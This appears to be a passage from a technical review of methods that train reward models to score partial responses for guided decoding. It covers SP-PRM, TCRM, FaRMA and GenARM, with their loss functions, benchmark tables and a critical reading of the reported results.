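Xie and colleagues try to deal with unreliable labels by checking them against a second reward model. Their method, SP-PRM, turns an ordinary reward model into one for prefixes:

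1. For each preference pair, the program draws a random number of cutting points, averaging five, and cuts both responses at each.
2. A reference reward model, trained on complete responses, scores the two prefixes.
3. If the reference model doesn't score the preferred response's prefix higher, the program drops the pair.
4. It weights each remaining pair by the reference model's confidence and trains the new reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

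For step 4, let $\Delta$ be the absolute difference between the reference model's two scores. The program converts it to a probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ and sets the weight to $1/H$, where

$$H = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

A tiny gap gives $p \approx 0.5$ and a weight of about 1.4. The weight rises to 5.2 for a gap of 3 points, 25 for a gap of 5, and about 2,000 for a gap of 10. The weight has no upper limit, so a few very easy pairs could dominate training unless the reference model's scores stay within a narrow range.

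Step 3 is stranger because the reference model is itself an ordinary complete-response reward model, whose judgement of prefixes is in doubt. Suppose the reply about the wool rug has reached "To remove the stain,", where "simply" sounds better as the next word but "first" leads to better advice. The inherited label favours "first". A reference model that scores how the fragment reads would favour "simply", so the program would discard the pair. The filter therefore removes the examples that could train a reward model to discount a confident opening. A copy of the reference model would already rank every remaining pair correctly, so nothing in the data trains the new model to depart from its rankings.

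Xie and colleagues use a reference model to guard against the loss of meaning they expect from strict consistency training. This safeguard limits the gain in label agreement, the share of pairs in which the preferred response's prefix scores higher. At 50 tokens, agreement rose from about 60% to about 65%. At 5 tokens, it was above 55% for the trained models, which is no clear improvement on the 57% they report for ordinary reward models.

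### What SP-PRM changed

On HH-RLHF, Xie and colleagues also tested a version that skips the reference model and trains on inherited labels alone, with essentially the PARGS loss. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with unguided ones, and the table gives the share of comparisons that each method won or tied.

| Decoder and base model | Original reward model | Inherited labels alone | SP-PRM |
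|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, Llama 3B | 56.3% | 46.0% | 57.0% |
| ARGS, Llama 8B | 52.7% | 47.7% | 55.3% |
| Best-of-16, Llama 3B | 69.0% | 64.3% | 67.0% |
| Best-of-16, Llama 8B | 67.3% | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| Best-of-64, Llama 3B | 71.7% | 67.0% | 77.7% |
| Best-of-64, Llama 8B | 70.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% |

Every figure is a multiple of one third of a percentage point, which is consistent with 300 prompts and a standard error of about 3 points. If so, SP-PRM's effect on ARGS is too small to distinguish from chance. Inherited labels alone made ARGS worse with both base models. In one published example, the resulting recipe for eggs with tomatoes ends "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." These results and the tie that Rashid and colleagues found are fairly good evidence that plain label inheritance does little to improve dialogue.

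The effect on mathematics was larger. The next table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Decoder | 1B, original | 1B, SP-PRM | 3B, original | 3B, SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 45.5 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 61.0 |
| Token-level beam search | 54.5 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| Best-of-8 | 50.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

With SP-PRM as the reward model, ARGS gained 7 points with the smaller base model and 6 with the larger. It was still slightly worse than unguided decoding, which solved 54.0% and 61.5%. The new reward model recovered most of the performance that ARGS had lost, perhaps because its scores are more accurate, or merely because they vary less from token to token and interfere less with the base model.

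The summary results need checking before anyone relies on them. Xie and colleagues list twelve ROUGE-L scores for guided decoding with each base model, and all twelve are exactly 0.0504 higher for the 3B model than for the 1B model. Separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amount to four decimal places twelve times. An error in preparing the table seems likely, and it would affect the scores for plain ARGS as much as those for SP-PRM.

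### Why did best-of-N improve too?

SP-PRM's extra training must have changed how the reward model ranks complete responses, because it also improved best-of-N, which scores only complete responses. Best-of-8 gained 10.5 and 6 points on GSM8K, and best-of-64 gained about 5 or 6 points on HH-RLHF. If the training had corrected only prefix scores, best-of-N would have selected the same responses as before.

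That isn't surprising, since the same weights score both kinds of text. The new model was also trained on more data, which for mathematics came from a dataset of paired solutions. On HH-RLHF, the 2-billion-parameter scorer also learned from a 7-billion-parameter reference model, since filtering and weighting pass on some of what the larger model learned. The HH-RLHF table suggests that this matters a good deal. Training on prefixes without the reference model lowered best-of-N's results in all four rows, and adding the reference model brought them back to about the original level or above.

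The rewards that Xie and colleagues report can't help separate these causes. On GSM8K, best-of-16 with SP-PRM has a higher average reward than best-of-16 with the original reward model (0.85 against 0.52 for the smaller base model). But picking the response that the original model scores highest from each batch already gives the highest possible average under that model. So either the two methods chose from different batches and SP-PRM's happened to be better, or SP-PRM scored the responses it had selected.

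ARGS could therefore have improved for reasons that have little to do with prefixes. A reward model that is better at judging arithmetic will probably score half a solution better too, even if all its extra training was on complete ones. The same doubt applies to PARGS, whose reward model was trained for an extra epoch. Neither group reports the control that would resolve this, which is to train the original reward model further on complete responses from the same data, for the same number of steps, and then use it in ARGS.

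## Can a reward model learn to predict its own final score?

A developer can use a reward model's score for a finished response as the training target for every prefix of that response. Unlike an inherited label, this score shows how good the response is. If a complete answer about the wool rug scores 2, training moves the score of its opening, "Start by blotting", towards 2. If another answer with the same opening scores −1, training also moves the opening's score towards −1. Under squared error, the best prediction for the opening is the average of the two final scores.

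Two methods from 2023 train a separate prefix scorer in this way. In reward-augmented decoding, Deng and Raffel fit the scorer to a complete-response reward model's scores for the responses in a preference dataset, so it learns the average score over the dataset's endings. In controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues have the base model finish each prefix and fit the scorer to the reward of the finished text, so it learns the average reward over the base model's endings.

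Training a network on rollouts takes much less compute than generating rollouts during decoding, which requires new ones for every candidate. The network can learn from a single rollout per training prefix because it combines information from similar prefixes.

Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested controlled decoding on TL;DR summaries, where it averaged a reward of 1.15, compared with 0.98 for unsteered sampling and 1.46 for ARGS. It also scored between the two on dialogue. The standard errors are too large to distinguish it from either method. A sensible training target therefore doesn't guarantee better text, because the scorer also has to learn to predict it well.

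### Two extra losses

Nikulkov dispenses with the separate scorer. In temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), the reward model's output at each token learns to predict the output that the same model will give at the end. The goal is

$$r(x, y_{1:i}) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y) \mid x, y_{1:i}\,]$$

The architecture and the preference data stay the same. Training adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, and the first, called lookahead consistency, compares every prefix score with the final one:

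$$L_{\text{LA}}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \big(r(x,y_{1:i}) - \text{sg}[r(x,y)]\big)^2$$

The symbol sg stands for *stop-gradient*, which treats the quantity in brackets as a fixed number when computing the weight update. If a prefix scores 1 and the finished response scores 3, the loss pushes the prefix score up but does not directly push the final score down. Without the stop-gradient, the model could reduce the loss by moving its final scores towards its poor early predictions.

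To see why this loss teaches the average, let $Z$ be the final score, which varies with the ending, and let $m$ be its average for a given prefix. For any prediction $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Z-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Z-m)^2] + (m-f)^2$$

The prediction affects only the last term, which is zero when $f = m$. For the prefix that leads to 6 or −6 with equal probability, predicting 0 gives an expected squared error of 36, and predicting 6 gives 72.

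The second term, smoothness, compares each score with the score one token later:

$$L_{\text{sm}}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big(r(x,y_{1:i-1}) - \text{sg}[r(x,y_{1:i})]\big)^2$$

Training each score to match the next one also leads to the average final score. The best score just before the last token is the average of the possible final scores. The best score one token earlier is the average of those averages, which is again the average final score, and the same is true of every earlier token. The stop-gradient matters because each score should move towards the next one, not the previous one. If the previous score is 1 and the next averages 3, minimising both squared gaps together would give 2 instead of the correct value, 3.

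Nikulkov points out that value networks in reinforcement learning use the same two kinds of target. They fit each prediction either to the final outcome or, in temporal-difference learning, to the next prediction. The full loss weights smoothness at 0.1 and lookahead at 0.01, and applies both terms to the preferred and rejected responses.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, lookahead alone at a weight of 0.01 raised accuracy on the first halves of responses from 53.4% to 77.9%. Smoothness alone at a weight of 0.1 raised it only to 61.1%. Setting either weight too high makes the model worse at judging complete responses. At a lookahead weight of 1, accuracy on full responses fell from 92.6% to 72.8%. The stop-gradient can't prevent this because the same model parameters produce both prefix scores and final scores.

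Nikulkov says that removing the stop-gradient from the lookahead term makes full-response accuracy fall faster, but the published ablation tables show the opposite at six of the seven weights tested. At a weight of 0.1, for example, accuracy is 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without it. Either someone swapped the tables' captions, or the stop-gradient matters less for accuracy than Nikulkov argues.

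### How much better are the prefix scores?

Nikulkov compared TCRM with two other ways to get a score at every token. ImplicitPRM takes its scores from a DPO model. TC-λ, which Maystre and colleagues developed in 2025 for classifying text, moves each prefix score towards a blend of later scores. All the models were trained on Skywork pairs.

| Starting model | First halves, TC-λ | First halves, ImplicitPRM | First halves, TCRM | Full responses, TCRM | Change from ordinary training |
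|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.6% | 73.6% | 63.5% | 84.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54.9% | 75.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.5% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 89.7% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% | 90.4% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.3% | 79.7% | 88.7% | 93.6% | +0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | not given | 78.3% | 88.9% | 93.6% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 79.8% | 84.7% | 92.5% | −0.1 |

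The largest model's accuracy on half-responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while its accuracy on full responses barely changed. (The abstract gives the starting point as 50%, which is typical of the smaller models.) The 1.7B model improved much less, from 52.3% to 57.6%. ImplicitPRM does better than TCRM on three of the four smallest Qwen models, but its accuracy on full responses is 6 to 11 points lower.

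Both TCRM and TC-λ improve sharply between 8B and 14B, which may again be partly due to the extra weight updates from the smaller batch size. The Llama model reached 84.7% with the larger batch, so good results don't require those updates.

A model trained at every position could also learn to use the clue that midpoint cuts give about the full response's length. Accuracy after a fixed number of tokens would better indicate how well the model would work during decoding, but Nikulkov doesn't report it.

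The gain carries over to some datasets better than others. A Llama model trained with TCRM on Skywork got 84.6% of Skywork halves right, 71.1% of UltraFeedback halves and 58.0% of HH-RLHF halves. Nikulkov observes that accuracy on full responses falls by similar amounts when the data changes. A developer steering text unlike the training data can therefore expect less accurate scores partway through a response, as with finished text.

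The scores are also much less noisy. For the Llama model, the mean squared step between tokens fell from 9.18 to 0.06, so a typical step is about a quarter of a point instead of 3 points. Over 100 tokens, steps of this size would fit a standard deviation of about 2.4 points in the final reward. The model's prefix scores typically differ from the final score by 1.1 points, so some excess movement remains. At $w = 1.5$, a typical step would now change a candidate's odds in ARGS by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 90.

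In one of Nikulkov's examples, a user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response gives 10 where it should give 8. The TCRM score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow, which is the kind of signal a decoder needs. The ordinary model's score fluctuates throughout. However, encouraging smooth scores penalises every change, including the ones that matter, and Nikulkov acknowledges a trade-off at informative tokens.

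### Finding the first wrong step

Nikulkov also tested TCRM on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that every step is right. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones.

| Model | Labels used in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Skywork | Whole responses | 23.7 |
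| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on mathematics | Whole responses | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Whole responses | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Individual steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Individual steps | 78.3 |

TCRM's lead over ImplicitPRM is small, and ImplicitPRM was ahead on the GSM8K part of the benchmark. Both are far behind the best models trained on step labels. Model size explains little of this gap, because the 7B Qwen model scores nearly as high as the 72B one. The step labels alone don't explain it either, because the Qwen models also start from a base specialised in mathematics, and two older Llama 3.1 8B models trained on step labels score below 30.

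The Skywork model's prefix scores predict preferences well, but they rarely locate an error in a calculation. A developer who wants to steer mathematical reasoning would need mathematical training data as well as the new loss.

### Only approximately an average

Nikulkov checked whether the errors in prefix scores on Skywork responses fit the assumption that each score is an exact average of the final score. Early scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, and this bias shrank as the text grew. A perfect predictor would show the same pattern, because until it is clear whether a response will be preferred or rejected, the best prediction lies between the final scores of the two groups.

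A second, more informative check is whether the error (the final score minus the prefix score) correlates with the prefix score. If the prefix score were a true average of the possible final scores, there would be no correlation, because the error couldn't be predicted from the prefix. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, so when a prefix score is high, the final score tends to be higher still. This means the model's predictions are not extreme enough. If they were too small by a constant factor, a developer could compensate with a larger $w$, but the size of the error may vary with position and topic.

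The score also often jumps at the end-of-sequence token. Nikulkov considers this natural, because a mistake or a correction could still follow until that token appears. A decoder therefore still has to treat the choice between stopping and continuing as a special case.

The averages also have two limits that better training wouldn't remove. They reflect the endings in the training data, which may differ from what the base model would write. Also, because the target is the model's own final score, TCRM learns to predict the errors in that score too. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers will give high scores to openings likely to lead to long answers.

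The strongest evidence that the prefix scores are useful comes from reinforcement learning. PPO, a common algorithm for tuning language models, normally trains a separate value network to predict the final reward from unfinished text. Nikulkov used a frozen TCRM model for both this prediction and the final reward, which cut peak GPU memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. Scores from a separate reward model remained comparable. In another comparison, where the value model had a small trainable adapter, Gemini 3 Pro rated the TCRM result better in 33.7% of cases and the ordinary one better in 34.3%.

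Nikulkov did not test guided decoding. PPO uses prefix scores to reduce noise in its updates, and errors in those scores can average out over many responses, whereas a single error in decoding can put the wrong word into the text. The test pairs came from existing datasets, so the higher accuracy on half-responses doesn't show how well TCRM ranks sibling prefixes.

### FaRMA predicts the best ending

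In 2025, Rashid and colleagues chose the best-completion value as their target, because the average can rank the opening of the best response below another opening. Their method, FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), alternates between two kinds of training. One is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses. The other takes prefixes of preferred responses and requires each prefix to score as high as its best one-token extension:

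$$L_{\text{max}} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[V(y_{1:i}) - \max_{v} V([y_{1:i}, v])\Big]^2$$

If this holds at every position, the best final reward passes back one token at a time, so each prefix's score equals the reward of its best possible completion. This second loss needs no preference labels.

An ordinary reward model would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary to find the maximum. Rashid and colleagues avoid this by changing the output layer. Their model takes the current prefix and returns a score for every possible next token at once, as a language model does with probabilities. During decoding, the program multiplies these scores by a weight and adds them to the base model's log-probabilities, calling the reward model only once per generated token, however large $k$ is.

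Rashid and colleagues prove that no prefix can outscore one that leads to the best response, but their proof assumes that the second loss passes real rewards back from finished responses. The two losses alone don't ensure this. Suppose no finished response earns more than 6, and a model gives 10 to every unfinished text. Some next token always leaves the text unfinished, so the highest next score is always 10 and the second loss is zero. The Bradley-Terry loss is unaffected because it covers only finished responses. Such a model would score every token that continues the text equally, and above any that ends it. Requiring every text to end at some maximum length would rule this model out, but the published training algorithm has no such requirement.

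Taking a maximum also favours overestimates. The preference data contains only one next token for most prefixes, so the network has to generalise to score the others. If 1,000 tokens had the same true value and the network's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest score would be about 1.6 points too high. Training would then pass that error back to earlier prefixes.

The experiments suggest that neither problem was severe enough to spoil the guidance. The base models were Llama 3.2 1B for summaries and Pythia 2.8B for dialogue, and a separate reward model trained on complete responses scored the output.

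| Method | TL;DR reward | TL;DR minutes | HH-RLHF reward | HH-RLHF minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |

The times are totals for 100 summaries and 50 dialogue responses. FaRMA averaged 2.99 seconds per summary, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier reward-guided methods. FaRMA's lead over ARGS on summaries is between two and three standard errors, but its lead on dialogue could be due to chance. With a reward model half the size, FaRMA's dialogue reward fell to 1.41, the same as ARGS's, and the time fell to 3 minutes.

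CARDS can reach higher rewards if it has more time. Rashid and colleagues set its target reward to DPO's average. With a higher target, it averaged 2.60 on summaries in 78 minutes and 2.81 on dialogue in 50 minutes. But these rewards don't guarantee good text. In a published CARDS response to a question about how to be morally good, the text turns into a description of an HIV protein. FaRMA's sample answer to the same question is on topic but repetitive. Another sample is a summary of a post by a woman who always has to suggest plans to her boyfriend. FaRMA's summary wrongly says that he is more likely to suggest them, and the ARGS and DPO summaries make much the same mistake.

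FaRMA's speed comes from its output layer, not from the best-completion target. A network with the same layer could learn average values instead and be just as fast. Rashid and colleagues didn't test that version, so their results don't show how much of the gain in reward comes from the target.

### GenARM builds the reward from token probabilities

Xu and colleagues don't give prefixes a target at all. In GenARM, published in 2024, the reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward of a response is its log-probability under that model:

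$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on complete pairs, with this sum multiplied by a constant. During decoding, the score of each candidate $v$ is

$$s(v) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) + w \log \pi_r(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

Like FaRMA, GenARM scores all the next tokens in one call.

GenARM has less freedom than an ordinary reward model in how it spreads a response's score across tokens, even though its loss again covers only complete responses. An ordinary reward model can give a response a score of 2 by assigning both points to the first token or both to the last. GenARM's token scores are log-probabilities, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. To shift 2 points from the third token to the first without changing any response's total, the model would have to lower the log-probability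 of every possible third token by 2, and their probabilities would then add up to only 0.14.

Xu and colleagues use this to prove uniqueness. Suppose two models, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, imply the same preferences between all complete responses. Their log-probabilities can then differ only by a constant $f(x)$ for each prompt $x$, so $\pi_2(y \mid x) = \pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{f(x)}$. Summing both sides over all responses gives $1 = e^{f(x)}$, so the constant is zero and the models are identical. The probabilities of complete responses determine the probability of each next token, so the token scores are fixed too.

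This result requires knowing the preferences between all possible responses. A dataset usually has only two responses per prompt, and many distributions fit those equally well. In practice, normalisation therefore restricts the token scores but doesn't fully determine them. ImplicitPRM also builds its scores from next-token probabilities, so its accuracy on halves of responses suggests that the restriction helps.

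Even a perfectly trained GenARM wouldn't sample exactly from $\pi^*$. If prefix A has two endings, worth 6 and −6, prefix B has one ending, worth 4, and there are no other responses, then $\pi_r$ gives A a probability of $(e^6 + e^{-6})/(e^6 + e^{-6} + e^4)$, or about 88%. When the base model has no preference between A and B, GenARM at $w = 1$ therefore chooses A 88% of the time, whereas the target distribution at $\beta = 1$ gives A a probability of 79%.

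The gap arises because $\pi_r$ counts every ending equally, even those the base model is unlikely to write. If the base model finished A well only 1% of the time, the target share of A would fall to 7%, but GenARM would still choose it 88% of the time. In this example, GenARM acts much like a decoder that uses best-completion values. Xu and colleagues prove that log-probabilities can represent any reward, and so any target distribution over complete responses. But their decoding rule normalises at every token, which generally produces a distribution different from the target.

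### GenARM's results

On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the base, GPT-4 compared GenARM with four other methods.

| Opponent | GenARM wins | Ties | GenARM losses | Opponent's time for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 7.7 s |
| Transfer Q* | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% | 130.5 s |
| CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 87.1 s |
| DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | not given |

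GenARM took 7.3 seconds. It clearly beat ARGS and performed about as well as DPO, which fine-tunes the base model. The Transfer Q* result provides little evidence about full rollouts. Xu and colleagues stopped each rollout after 20 tokens to save time, so the reward model still scored unfinished text.

In Xu and colleagues' test, GenARM was only 6% faster than ARGS, although ARGS scored ten candidates per token, whereas Rashid and colleagues found a sixfold difference between one call and ten. Perhaps the ARGS program in Xu and colleagues' test scored the ten candidates in parallel. If so, much of FaRMA's speed advantage would depend on the software and hardware.

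Xu and colleagues also used 7-billion-parameter reward models to steer Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On the 70-billion-parameter model, GenARM recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO achieved by training the model itself. ARGS produced gibberish at its usual weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4. GenARM still beat ARGS at every size.

GenARM also beat best-of-16 in direct comparisons at all three sizes. When each method was compared with GPT-4 instead, GenARM had the higher raw win rate, but best-of-16 had the higher rate after a correction for response length. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to best-of-16's short responses, which the correction favours. Neither result removes the doubt raised by the long translations described earlier, where GenARM did about as badly as ARGS.

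Later work has mostly extended GenARM to several preferences at once. To let a user balance helpfulness against harmlessness, GenARM needs a separate reward model for each quality. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model that takes the desired balance as an input. With three qualities, it generated 512 tokens in 39 seconds, compared with 48 seconds for GenARM, and its responses followed the requested balance more closely. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shares more of the parameters between the qualities and reports a further 18.5% gain on safety prompts in hypervolume, a measure of how good and how varied the available trade-offs are. Both methods keep GenARM's formula for token scores, so their gains don't show that the formula measures prefixes any better.

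### Choosing between the targets

The methods differ in what a prefix score stands for, and in whose endings determine it.

| Method | What the score represents | Whose endings count | Training material | Reward-model calls per token, 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-augmented decoding | Average reward | The dataset's | Preference data and a trained reward model | 10 |
| Controlled decoding | Average reward | The base model's | Rollouts and a trained reward model | 10 |
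| TCRM | Average of its own final score | The dataset's | Preference pairs | 10, if used as in ARGS |
| FaRMA | Best possible reward | All possible endings | Preference pairs and prefixes from them | 1 |
| GenARM | One token's share of a log-probability | All possible endings | Preference pairs | 1 |

Only controlled decoding needs new text from the base model, so only its target changes with that model. The other methods are easier to move to a new base model, but their scores can't reflect how that model tends to finish a text. GenARM's reward model took slightly longer to train than an ordinary one of the same size (12,162 seconds against 11,722).

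None of the five is meant to predict the soft value, which would make token-by-token sampling exact. A network trained with squared-error loss on base-model rollouts could learn it if the target were $\exp(\beta r)$ instead of $r$. The network would then predict the average of $\exp(\beta r)$, and taking the logarithm and dividing by $\beta$ would give the soft value. But rare, high rewards would dominate training. At $\beta = 1$, an ending with a reward of 6 has a target of about 403, while an ending with a reward of 0 has a target of 1.

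The published tests don't show which target works best. Rashid and colleagues compared FaRMA with controlled decoding but not with GenARM, and nobody has reported using TCRM to steer a decoder. A fair comparison would require training all the scorers from the same starting model on the same preference pairs, then using each to steer the same base model.
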